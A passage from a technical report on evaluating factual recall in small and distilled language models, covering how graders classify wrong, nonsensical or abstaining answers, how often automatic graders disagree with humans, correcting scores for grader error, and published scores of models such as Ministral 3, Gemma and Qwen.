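A nonsensical response may neither contain the reference answer nor contradict it. Such a response counts as "not attempted" under the original definition, which doesn't require the model to say that it doesn't know.

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) describe three kinds of response that the grader marked as not attempted on *KoSimpleQA*, a set of 938 questions about Korean culture.

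The first is a false refusal, in which the model invents a reason for not answering. When asked for the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award, a model produced the phrase "Persona Non Grata" and said there were no clear records. The records exist, and the winner was the soprano Sumi Jo.

The second is an irrelevant answer. One question was about the courtesy name of a painter who entered government service with the help of Kim Chang-jip. The correct answer is Wonbaek, the courtesy name of Jeong Seon. The model confidently named a different painter, Kim Hong-do, praised his talent and gave no courtesy name. This factual error didn't directly contradict the reference, which contains only the courtesy name.

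The third is broken text. A model was asked which piece the pianist Seong-jin Cho played to win the International Chopin Piano Competition. Its answer began with his name and then became a mixture of languages and invented words such as "coodagonium".

Ko and colleagues added rules to the SimpleQA Verified prompt so that all three count as incorrect. A response now counts as not attempted only if the model clearly says that it doesn't know or can't answer, and offers no guess or explanation. On responses from HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B Think, the grader agreed with human experts on whether a response was incorrect or not attempted 75.27% of the time with the initial prompt and 97.58% of the time with the revised one.

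Ko and colleagues used a distilled model for this check. According to CLOVA's *A new seed grows in the AI ecosystem* (2025), its developers removed parameters from a trained model, then used distillation from a larger teacher to recover the lost performance. The result is directly relevant to distilled models, but it comes from only one. Ko and colleagues don't report how many responses the experts read, or whether they tested the new rules on responses other than those that prompted the rules. If they didn't, agreement on new responses could be lower.

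The rules also conflict in places. The revised prompt keeps an older example in which a response that lists several pairs of names without choosing one is graded "not attempted". Under a later rule, however, any response that expresses uncertainty but still speculates is incorrect. Similarly, "I cannot find any information" is an acceptable abstention in one part of the prompt, while a claim that no records exist is an error in another. Different graders will probably give different grades to responses that fall between the two.

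The old rules make a weak student model look better than it is, because the grader records these failures as abstentions and weak students produce more of them.

| What the student does | Responses | Original rules | KoSimpleQA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer | 50 | Correct | Correct |
| Gives a wrong answer | 650 | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Says that it doesn't know | 100 | Not attempted | Not attempted |
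| Produces broken text, an irrelevant answer or a false refusal | 200 | Not attempted | Incorrect |

The student's share of incorrect responses is 65% under the original rules and 85% under the revised ones. Suppose a better student never produced broken text and gave 100 correct answers, 800 wrong ones and 100 "I don't know" responses. Its share would be 80% under both sets of rules. The original rules would therefore make the weaker student look more cautious, although both said "I don't know" equally often.

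Counting nonsense as incorrect also makes hallucinated details harder to count, because it mixes invented facts with failures to write a sentence. "Coodagonium", for example, isn't a false statement about music. Evaluators could avoid this problem by following UK AISI's policy, which gives unusable output no credit but lets them record the reason, such as a refusal, an empty response or an invalid format. Readers can then see how many of a student's incorrect responses contained a wrong fact.

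A high share of "not attempted" grades may also come from the wording of the prompt. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that, with no extra instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it tested again, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Jackson and colleagues instead tell models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Evaluators can therefore compare two student models' abstentions only if both models received the same instructions.

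### Six answers under three sets of rules

The following responses are invented and were graded by hand using each prompt's rules. For the height of Everest, the revised prompts use a range of 1% on either side, from 8,761 to 8,937 metres.

| Question and reference | Student's response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | KoSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which Polish poet won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Literature? Wisława Szymborska | "Wislawa Szimborska" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
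| What is the capital of Australia? Canberra | "Canberra, which British settlers founded in 1788." | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| How high is Mount Everest in metres? 8,849 | "8,900" | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| In what year did the Berlin Wall fall? 1989 | "1987, 1988 or 1989. I'm not sure which." | Incorrect | Not attempted | Unclear |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? George Eliot | "The name can't be given, as no clear records of the author survive." | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect |
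| How many keys does a standard piano have? 88 | "A piano keys of keys the keyboardium keys keys" | Not attempted | Not attempted | Incorrect |

Four of the six verdicts change. The verdict on the Berlin Wall response is unclear under KoSimpleQA because KoSimpleQA's example conflicts with its later rule.

Under SimpleQA Verified, this student has three correct answers, three abstentions and no incorrect responses. Yet it misspelled a poet's name, invented a founding date, gave the wrong height for Everest and claimed that nobody knows who wrote *Middlemarch*. KoSimpleQA's rules catch the *Middlemarch* claim, but no version catches the misspelling or the founding date.

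An evaluator who wants to count such errors can keep the three grades and also have the grader label whether a name is misspelled, whether a number matches exactly or only falls within the range, and whether the response adds any claim that the reference doesn't cover. The evaluator would still need to check the added claims against a source, but would know which responses to check.

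## How often automatic graders disagree with people

An automatic grader, whether a matching rule or a language model, can reject a correct answer (a strict error) or accept a wrong one (a lenient error). Researchers measure both kinds of error by having people grade the same answers. Agreement between the grader and people ranges from almost perfect to barely better than chance, depending on which model wrote the answers and what the people checked them against.

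### Human grades for 1,490 answers

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues gave 12 question-answering systems the same 301 questions, drawn at random from Natural Questions, and collected 1,490 distinct answers. Two of the researchers, who could search the web, judged every answer without knowing which system had written it. They disagreed on 202 answers, and a third person settled those.

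The InstructGPT model text-davinci-003, which was also Alpaca's teacher, scored 12.6% under exact match when answering closed-book, but people judged 71.4% of its answers correct. When the prompt included 64 sample questions with their answers, the exact-match score rose to 33.9% and the human score to 75.8%. The samples added 21 points under exact match but only about 4 under human grading, so most of the exact-match gain came from phrasing.

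Across all the systems, exact match marked 493 correct answers wrong. About half reworded the reference answer. Another fifth answered questions that have several correct answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly, and 15% were either more or less specific than the reference. About 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong references. One question asked for the largest ethnic group in Mexico, and its reference was "K'iche" instead of the correct answer, "Mestizos".

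Automatic graders recovered many of these answers but also accepted false ones. People had marked 86 of InstructGPT's answers wrong, and 47 of these contained claims that the researchers couldn't attribute to a source. Of those 47, InstructGPT accepted 30, the BEM classifier accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9. InstructGPT was grading its own answers, which may partly explain why it accepted the most.

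As a grader, InstructGPT gave these answers an overall score of 77.1%, which is close to the human figure of 71.4% only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It accepted about 232 of the 301 answers, including at least 30 wrong ones, so it must have rejected at least 13 of the 215 correct answers.

The graders' mistakes also changed the ranking. BEM and InstructGPT scored the version without sample questions 4 and 9 points higher, respectively, than the version with them, while people scored it 4 points lower. The version without sample questions tended to write long statements with extra information. A distilled student that learned to write this way from its teacher could gain the same unearned advantage over a control that gives shorter answers.

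### Nine graders on the same answers

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares nine graders on 998 answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The answers come from EVOUNA, a 2023 collection that labels each answer by whether it agrees with the reference. They were written by GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4, Microsoft's New Bing and FiD, which reads retrieved passages. These systems are older and mostly large, so the graders' error rates may not hold for a small distilled model.

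People labeled 400 of the 998 answers: all 167 on which FactForm, the researchers' own grader, disagreed with at least one of three other grader models, and 233 drawn at random from the rest. The researchers then weighted the labels to represent the full set. Two annotators, instructed not to use language models, looked up the facts and judged each answer without seeing the reference. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85 on the random answers and 0.50 on the disputed ones, so people also found the disputed answers hard to judge. After a third person settled 44 disagreements, 272 answers were labeled correct, 112 wrong, and 16 either abstentions or impossible to decide.

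| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 |
| Grader model, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 |
| Grader model, any score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 |
| Grader model, correct or wrong | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
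| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

For graders that give partial credit, the strict error is the average amount by which the scores of correct answers fall below 1, and the lenient error is the average score of wrong answers. All four grader models ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Exact match rejected 82% of the correct answers. In a pilot for the same study, which asked two newer models for concise answers only, it rejected 42% of the correct answers. The classifiers BEM and PEDANTS accepted about 40% and 32% of wrong answers, respectively, which makes the score of 82.8% that a close copy of BEM gave LLaMA 2 even harder to believe. Containment had a lower average error than either classifier.

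About half the answers in the sample are marked correct in EVOUNA and half wrong, which is a larger share of wrong answers than strong systems usually have. Correct answers missing from the reference are therefore more common in the sample than in GPT-4's ordinary output, and the strict errors are probably higher than they would be on a random sample of its answers.

Errors from strict grading can also mislead a developer deciding when a model should abstain. In the pilot, two models answered 300 questions and gave each answer a probability of being right. Feng and colleagues compared ways of adjusting those probabilities. On 141 held-out answers, the adjustments that looked best under exact match did worse than no adjustment when scored against human labels. A system that gave only answers with an adjusted probability of at least 0.8 would withhold about 57 more correct answers per 100 but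 only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat on new questions, the effect was much smaller and could be due to chance.

### Filling gaps in the reference with retrieved evidence

A reference answer can be incomplete, too narrow or out of date. One EVOUNA question asks for the largest city in Ohio, and the reference answer is Cleveland, although Columbus is now larger. The grader model that labeled each answer either correct or wrong marked "Columbus" wrong. Its prompt limited it to the evidence supplied, so it couldn't correct the reference.

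By Feng and colleagues' estimate, about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks wrong are factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct are false. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. FactForm uses this difference:

1. A language model reads the question, but not the answer, and writes up to three Wikipedia searches.
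2. It turns the passages into a short factual note or reports that they don't settle the question.
3. The grader compares the answer with the references. If they match, the answer scores 1 and the grader doesn't consult the note.
4. If they don't match, the answer scores 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
5. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the grader gives 0.85 to an answer that is less precise than the reference and 0.6 to one that supplies only some of the requested items. For any other answer, it relies on its own knowledge and gives 0.75 if it judges the answer correct, 0.5 if it is unsure and 0 if it judges the answer wrong.

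A script then cuts the score by three quarters if the answer includes a false statement about what the question asks. The grader's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct makes up 10% of the final score. The model writes the searches without seeing the answer, so it can't look for passages that support the answer.

Compared with the correct-or-wrong grader, FactForm cuts the strict error from 0.198 to 0.082. But it raises the lenient error from 0.027 to 0.073, which makes it a worse choice for an evaluator who mainly wants to catch invented facts. One question asked which number on the Beaufort scale is a gale. The answer is 8, but a loosely worded note gave gales a range of 8 to 9, and FactForm accepted "9". It also has an instruction to ignore errors in details that the question doesn't ask about, so it would still accept the false founding date in the Canberra example.

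Most of FactForm's improvement over the correct-or-wrong grader came from the form and from letting the grader use its own knowledge, rather than from retrieval. FactForm's average error was 0.077 with the retrieved note and 0.087 without it, compared with 0.112 for the correct-or-wrong grader. The improvement also depended on the grading model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm had an average error of 0.071 on the answers that every grading model scored, compared with about 0.05 for the three simpler graders, although that difference could be chance. Even with DeepSeek, the correct-or-wrong grader was more accurate than FactForm on answers that EVOUNA marks correct. Evaluators with complete, current references may gain little from FactForm, which costs about four times as much per answer.

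### Why agreement ranges from 0.97 to 0.144

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, report much better agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two people each graded 400 short answers to questions on mathematics, reading comprehension and general facts. GPT-4o had written half the answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash the other half. Gemini's kappa was 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other, about the same as the 0.95 between the two people. Gemini's lowest kappa on any set of questions was 0.82, with one of the people on HotpotQA.

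The high kappa doesn't contradict the 20% strict error in the FactForm study, because the annotators had different tasks. Chauhan and colleagues asked people to compare each answer with the reference, so a person and a grader that both rejected "Columbus" would count as agreeing. Feng and colleagues asked people to find out whether the answer was true. The high kappa shows that the grader applied the reference much as a person would, but it doesn't show whether the reference was correct. The sample also contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, which makes a high kappa more likely.

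Long answers to technical questions are harder to grade. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade its own answers to questions about Korean fire-safety law against official replies from the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers graded the same answers with the relevant statutes at hand, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88.

| | People: correct | People: wrong |
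|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

When GPT-4o graded its own answers, it agreed with people on 88.3% of them (a kappa of about 0.74). It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, or 15% of the correct ones, and wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers, or about 3% of the wrong ones. Most of the wrongly rejected answers were more detailed than the brief official answer, and GPT-4o penalized the extra detail. A grader therefore doesn't always favor its own answers.

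The lowest agreement comes from a small model. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested an assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. It runs on Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta made partly by distillation from larger Llama models. Three people and GPT-5.4 rated its responses to 43 questions for correctness on a scale of 0, 1 or 2. The kappa between GPT-5.4 and the people was only 0.144, and they gave the same score to 18 of the 43 responses. (This version of kappa gives partial credit for scores one step apart.)

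Several differences from the Chauhan study could explain the gap. The assistant used retrieved passages to write longer responses about university policy, and many of these responses were partly correct. A three-point scale also gives raters more ways to disagree. The human raters averaged a kappa of 0.60 with each other, so the grader had a less stable standard to match. With only 43 responses, a few changed ratings would move the figure considerably.

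Size alone can't be the explanation, because the same model produced a kappa of 0.463 in another test. The assistant normally runs a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B that stores its parameters less precisely. When Farinas and colleagues tested the full-precision version, people's average correctness rating rose from 1.24 to 1.43, but GPT-5.4's rose only from 1.44 to about 1.48. An evaluator using only GPT-5.4 would have concluded that compression did almost no harm. The two versions also ran on different software, which may explain some of the difference in quality, but GPT-5.4's ratings reflected little of it whatever the cause.

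### Graders that prefer their own knowledge

GPT-4o and other graders lost accuracy when Lee and colleagues replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones. They tested 13 graders on four sets of questions. The losses were particularly large when the reference and the answer being graded contained the same false name. The graders should have marked these answers correct because they matched the reference, but often marked them wrong.

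To check the cause, Lee and colleagues first had each grader answer the questions itself. When they replaced the reference with the grader's own wrong answer, accuracy barely changed. The graders could follow the instructions but often didn't when the reference conflicted with what they had learned. Larger graders were not consistently better, and neither detailed instructions nor worked examples solved the problem. A version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering did much better than the ordinary version. Its accuracy on the science questions fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version's fell from 98.6% to 49.3%.

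Similar cases occur without deliberately false references. *Task Matters* (2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 examples and found that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge when the two disagreed. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked Gemini 2.5 Flash's grading of 30 answers from Olmo 2 13B and found one mistake. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the grader accepted a sensible answer about the book although the reference was about the 2003 film. One mistake in 30 gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 17% for the error rate, so the check is too small to establish that the grader is reliable.

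Overriding the reference helps when the grader is right and the reference is out of date, as with Columbus. It is riskier when the grader is also the student's teacher. If the teacher has learned the wrong opening year for a bridge, 1934, and the student has copied the mistake, the teacher may accept "1934" even when the reference answer is "1932". A grader from another model family is less likely to share the mistake, though models trained on similar text can still have errors in common.

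### Correcting a score

If people have graded enough answers to measure both error rates, an evaluator can correct the grader's score. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, or 1 minus the strict error. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, or 1 minus the lenient error. The observed score combines correctly accepted and wrongly accepted answers:

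$$\text{observed} = \text{true accuracy} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true accuracy}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true accuracy gives

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

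In the FactForm study, the correct-or-wrong grader had a sensitivity of 0.802 and a specificity of 0.973. If a student model scores 40% with such a grader, its estimated true accuracy is

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.973 - 1}{0.802 + 0.973 - 1} = \frac{0.373}{0.775} \approx 0.48$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 481 would be correct. The grader would accept 386 of those and 14 of the 519 wrong ones, for a total of 400.

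*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in the score and both error rates. It also proposes a way to divide the human labeling between correct and wrong answers that narrows the interval. Fiedler (2026) says in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that uncorrected scores without intervals remain common.

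### When most of a student's answers are wrong

Even if a grader rarely accepts wrong answers, many of the answers it accepts can be wrong when the student model makes mistakes on most questions. Suppose a student answers 50 of 1,000 questions (5%) correctly. If the grader accepts about 40 of those answers and about 26 of the 950 wrong ones, the student scores about 6.6%, but about 39% of the accepted answers (26 of 66) are wrong.

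| True accuracy | Observed score | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.5% | 3% |
| 20% | 18.2% | 12% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 39% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 77% |

This grader understates accuracies above 12% and overstates those below, so it makes a weak student look closer to a strong teacher than it is. With BEM's error rates, a student that is right 5% of the time would score about 42%, and 90% of its accepted answers would be wrong.

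Chae and colleagues report a score in this range, 6.55%, for the small model Exaone 3.5 2.4B on the fire-safety questions without supporting documents. If GPT-4o made grading errors at the same rates as on its own answers, Exaone's true accuracy was about 4%, and nearly half of its accepted answers were wrong. These are only rough estimates, because nobody measured the error rates on Exaone's answers.

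The correction is also much less certain at low scores. Suppose people reread 112 of a student's wrong answers and find that the grader accepted three. The lenient error is 2.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 7.6%. If the error is 0.9%, an observed score of 6.6% means a true accuracy of about 7%. If it is 7.6%, the formula gives a negative number, which evaluators would report as zero, so they couldn't tell from this sample whether the student got any answers right.

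Having people reread every accepted answer takes less work and is more informative. In the example, only 66 of the 1,000 answers were accepted, and rereading them shows how many are really correct. People would still need to sample the 934 rejected answers for correct ones, but there would be only about 10 among them. The grader's count of wrong answers (934) is therefore close to the true count (950), even though its list of facts the student knows is unreliable.

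### Measuring error rates on the student's own answers

A grader's error rates can safely be measured once and applied to every model only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on each model's answers. Fiedler tested this condition using MMLU-Pro answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and measured each grader's quality with a single number, Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0.

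| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Chance could explain the differences between the two models in mathematics but not in biology, where Mistral Large was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. Applying the same error rates to both models could reverse the result, and one such comparison favored the less accurate model with high confidence. The correct-or-wrong grader in the FactForm study had a J of 0.775, so differences this large may be unusual when a grader has a short reference answer, though smaller ones can still matter.

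Distillation could easily cause such a difference because it changes how a student writes. Suppose a student and an undistilled control are both right on 20% of questions, and the grader accepts 80.2% of correct answers from each. It also accepts 2.7% of the control's wrong answers but 8% of the student's, which sound more plausible. The control then scores 18.2% and the student 22.4%. If the evaluator corrects both scores with the control's error rates, the control's score becomes 20.0% and the student's 25.5%. The correction has widened the gap between two equally accurate models from 4.2 to 5.5 points.

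The gap widens because the formula divides by J. Dividing by a J of 0.775 widens it modestly, but dividing by 0.3 would more than triple it. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction became worse than no correction when the grader's quality differed enough between models. Fiedler therefore advises evaluators to report J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals for both. Even if the interval for the difference includes zero, a shared correction may not be safe, since a small sample could easily miss a real difference.

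Another method, PPI++, performed better in the simulations. It starts with the accuracy that people found in a labeled sample of a model's answers, then adds some or all of the difference between the grader's score on the full test and its score on that sample. If people mark 20% of the sample correct, and the grader marks 18% of the sample and 19% of the full test correct, the fully adjusted estimate is 21%. PPI++ usually applies only part of the adjustment, chosen to make the estimate less variable. It needs human labels for each model, so the evaluator can't reuse error rates measured on another model.

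Without human labels, an evaluator can still test whether a grader catches obvious errors. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) distilled a model with 0.6 billion parameters to summarise news articles and used three other models to grade the summaries. As a check, Chaganti also gave the graders 30 summaries paired with the wrong article, and they rejected all of them. Chaganti points out that this doesn't show the graders would detect one plausible invented detail in an otherwise correct summary. For closed questions, an evaluator could test for such small errors by changing one digit or letter in each of several known correct answers and counting how many altered answers the grader still accepts.

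## Published scores of released distilled models

Most people choose a small model by comparing scores that its developer or a testing firm has published, without grading any answers themselves. These scores give a rough idea of how many facts a distilled model can recall, but they seldom show what distillation contributed. Some developers publish no scores for closed-book recall.

### Ministral 3 beside its teacher

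The most useful figures are in *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), which lists three students next to their teacher. Mistral AI made the students, with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. To make the 14B student, it pruned the teacher by removing whole layers and narrowing the rest, then trained the remaining network to match the teacher's probabilities, using forward KL as the loss. It pruned the 14B student to make the 8B one, and the 8B to make the 3B, with Mistral Small 3.1 as the teacher each time.

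Liu and colleagues tested the student models before training them to follow instructions. For the two closed-book sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the prompt contained five worked examples ("5-shot"). All scores are percentages.

| Test | Teacher, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Natural Questions | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
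| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

The 3B student keeps about 75% of its teacher's score on TriviaQA and 64% on Natural Questions. On MMLU it keeps 87%, or about 82% after subtracting from both scores the 25% expected from random guessing. All three students beat the teacher on MATH, so math scores alone would not show that the smallest student lost 20 points on TriviaQA.

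The MATH result may be less surprising than it looks. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues found that a 3B student learned more mathematics from an instruction-tuned version of Mistral Small than from the base version, while its TriviaQA score hardly changed. They don't specify which version's scores appear in the teacher's column. If those scores are from the base version and the students learned from the instruction-tuned one, the students didn't necessarily outscore their teacher.

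The losses on TriviaQA and Natural Questions also have more than one possible cause, and the scores measure only the combined effect of pruning and distillation. Pruning deletes parameters that may have stored facts, and the distillation that follows may restore some of those facts or overwrite others.

Liu and colleagues also ran the base models of two rival families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, through the same software.

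| Model | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.8 | 48.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.0 | 29.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 53.0 | 40.5 |

Gemma comes first on trivia and last on mathematics at both sizes. The paper's text claims that Ministral 3 14B is significantly better than Gemma 3 12B on every benchmark, but the TriviaQA column contradicts this. Google distilled the Gemma 3 models, and Liu and colleagues don't describe the Qwen base models as distilled, but the families differ in too many other ways to attribute Gemma's higher trivia scores to distillation. For example, Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and the Ministral students on between 1 and 3 trillion, and each company chose its own training text.

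### Gemma 3 and the gap in Gemma 4

Google trained every Gemma 3 model with distillation, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Kamath, Ferret and colleagues, 2025). At each position in the training text, the student learned from a sample of 256 tokens and the teacher's probabilities for them. The report doesn't name the teacher. Its TriviaQA and Natural Questions scores are for the base models with five examples in the prompt, and its SimpleQA scores are for the finished, instruction-following models with no examples.

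| Model | Training tokens | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 39.8 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 65.8 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 78.2 | 31.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 trillion | 85.5 | 36.1 | 10.0 |

Recall rises with size, but the larger students were also trained on up to seven times as much text, so size may not explain the whole increase. Google's much larger Gemini 2.0 Pro scores 44.3 on SimpleQA in the same report, but nobody outside Google knows whether a Gemini model was the teacher, so that figure can't be treated as the teacher's score.

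Kamath and colleagues describe Gemma 3 4B as competitive with Gemma 2 27B, a previous-generation model with almost seven times as many parameters. The 4B model scores much higher on MATH, with 75.6 to the older model's 55.6. On SimpleQA, however, it scores 4.0 to the older model's 9.2, which means it gives fewer than half as many correct answers. "Competitive" fairly describes its average over many tests, but doesn't reliably indicate how often it will get a name or date right.

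The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison. Its smallest model, E2B, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with about a tenth of the parameters, counting only the 2.3 billion "effective" parameters of E2B's roughly 5 billion. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, E2B scores 43.4 and Gemma 3 27B scores 42.4. But the report gives no scores for TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA, so readers can't check whether E2B also recalls far fewer facts than the model it matches. El Abd and colleagues don't mention distillation either. They write only that pre-training was similar to Gemma 3's, so Google probably distilled Gemma 4 too, but that isn't certain.

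Both Gemma reports state, in identical wording, that adding examples of hedging and refusals to the training data improves results on factuality metrics. A single SimpleQA score per model can't confirm this, because it doesn't show how often the model declined to answer.

### Rates built on three grades

Evaluators combine the counts of the three grades in different ways. Write $C$, $W$ and $N$ for the numbers of correct, wrong and unattempted answers, and $T$ for their total. Accuracy is $C/T$. Accuracy among attempted answers is $C/(C+W)$, which ignores abstentions. SimpleQA's combined score is the harmonic mean of these two rates, which simplifies to

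$$F = \frac{2C}{T + C + W}$$

Artificial Analysis uses a different measure for AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

$$H = \frac{W}{W + N}$$

The firm also includes partly correct answers in the denominator. It also publishes an index, $100 \times (C - W)/T$, which runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts a point for every wrong answer.

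Suppose two student models receive the same 100 questions. Student A gets 8 right and 90 wrong, and abstains on 2. Student B gets 7 right and 33 wrong, and abstains on 60. The last column shows a model that abstains on every question.

| Measure | Student A | Student B | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8% | 7% | 0% |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | 8.2% | 17.5% | Undefined |
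| Harmonic mean | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 98% | 35% | 0% |
| Index | −82 | −26 | 0 |

A is slightly more accurate than B but gives almost three times as many false answers. B does better on the other measures, but the useless model scores better than both on the hallucination rate and the index.

The harmonic mean, $F$, also discourages guessing much less than it seems to. A guess raises $F$ on average whenever its chance of being right is above $F/2$, which is only 5% for student B. If B guessed on all 60 questions it had declined and got 4 right, its harmonic mean would rise from 0.10 to 0.11 despite 56 more false answers. Guessing never lowers plain accuracy, but it raises the expected score on the index only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

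A hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a false answer instead of abstaining. It is easy to mistake for the share of all responses that are false. A strong model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 1 abstention has a rate of 90%. Student B's rate is only 35%, but it gives 33 false answers. The two figures are much closer for weak students, because they answer so few questions correctly.

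Epoch AI reports plain accuracy on SimpleQA Verified because it is easier to interpret. It instructs models to guess, using a wording it chose after testing nine on 12 models. This makes the scores more comparable, because cautious models no longer lose credit for facts they know but would decline to state. However, readers can't tell from the scores which small models would normally admit ignorance.

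### Small models on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis has tested many small models. The articles with the figures below don't describe any of them as distilled, but the scores are still useful for judging what a distilled student's score would mean. The Qwen scores are from *Qwen3.5 small models* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the scores for MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, are from a September 2026 Artificial Analysis article.

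| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 12.7% | 84% | −61 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.8% | 80% | −57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.7% | 82% | −56 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 22% | −12 |

Qwen3.5 4B scored 27 on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, up from 18 for Qwen3 4B, but its accuracy on factual questions was only a tenth of a point higher. This fits Li's finding that newer models recall no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. The newer Qwen model's small improvement on the AA-Omniscience index came mainly from giving fewer wrong answers.

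MiniCPM5-2B has by far the best index in the table and the lowest accuracy. It attempted only 29% of the questions and got about 28% of those right. In the same September article, Qwen3.5 9B had an accuracy of 16% and an index of −53, which implies that it answered about 69% of all the questions incorrectly. SimpleQA's measure, a harmonic mean, would reverse the ranking, with roughly 0.12 for MiniCPM5-2B and 0.17 for Qwen3.5 9B. MiniCPM5-2B would probably be better for someone who can look things up after an "I don't know", but someone who can check every answer might prefer Qwen3.5 9B because it gives more correct ones.

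The smaller model in the same family, MiniCPM5-1B, comes close to declining every question. In *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), it scored −1 on the index, while other models with fewer than two billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. It later had the lowest hallucination rate on the original AA-Omniscience leaderboard, at 1%. Together, these two figures mean that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis reasonably calls abstaining the more honest choice, but a reader who saw only the hallucination rate might think this model was the most reliable source of facts on the leaderboard.

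The same pattern appears in larger open models. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compares Gemma 4 31B with GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. Both scored 39 on the Intelligence Index, but Gemma scored −45 on AA-Omniscience, while GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis attributes such gaps to model size and says that more reasoning can't close them.

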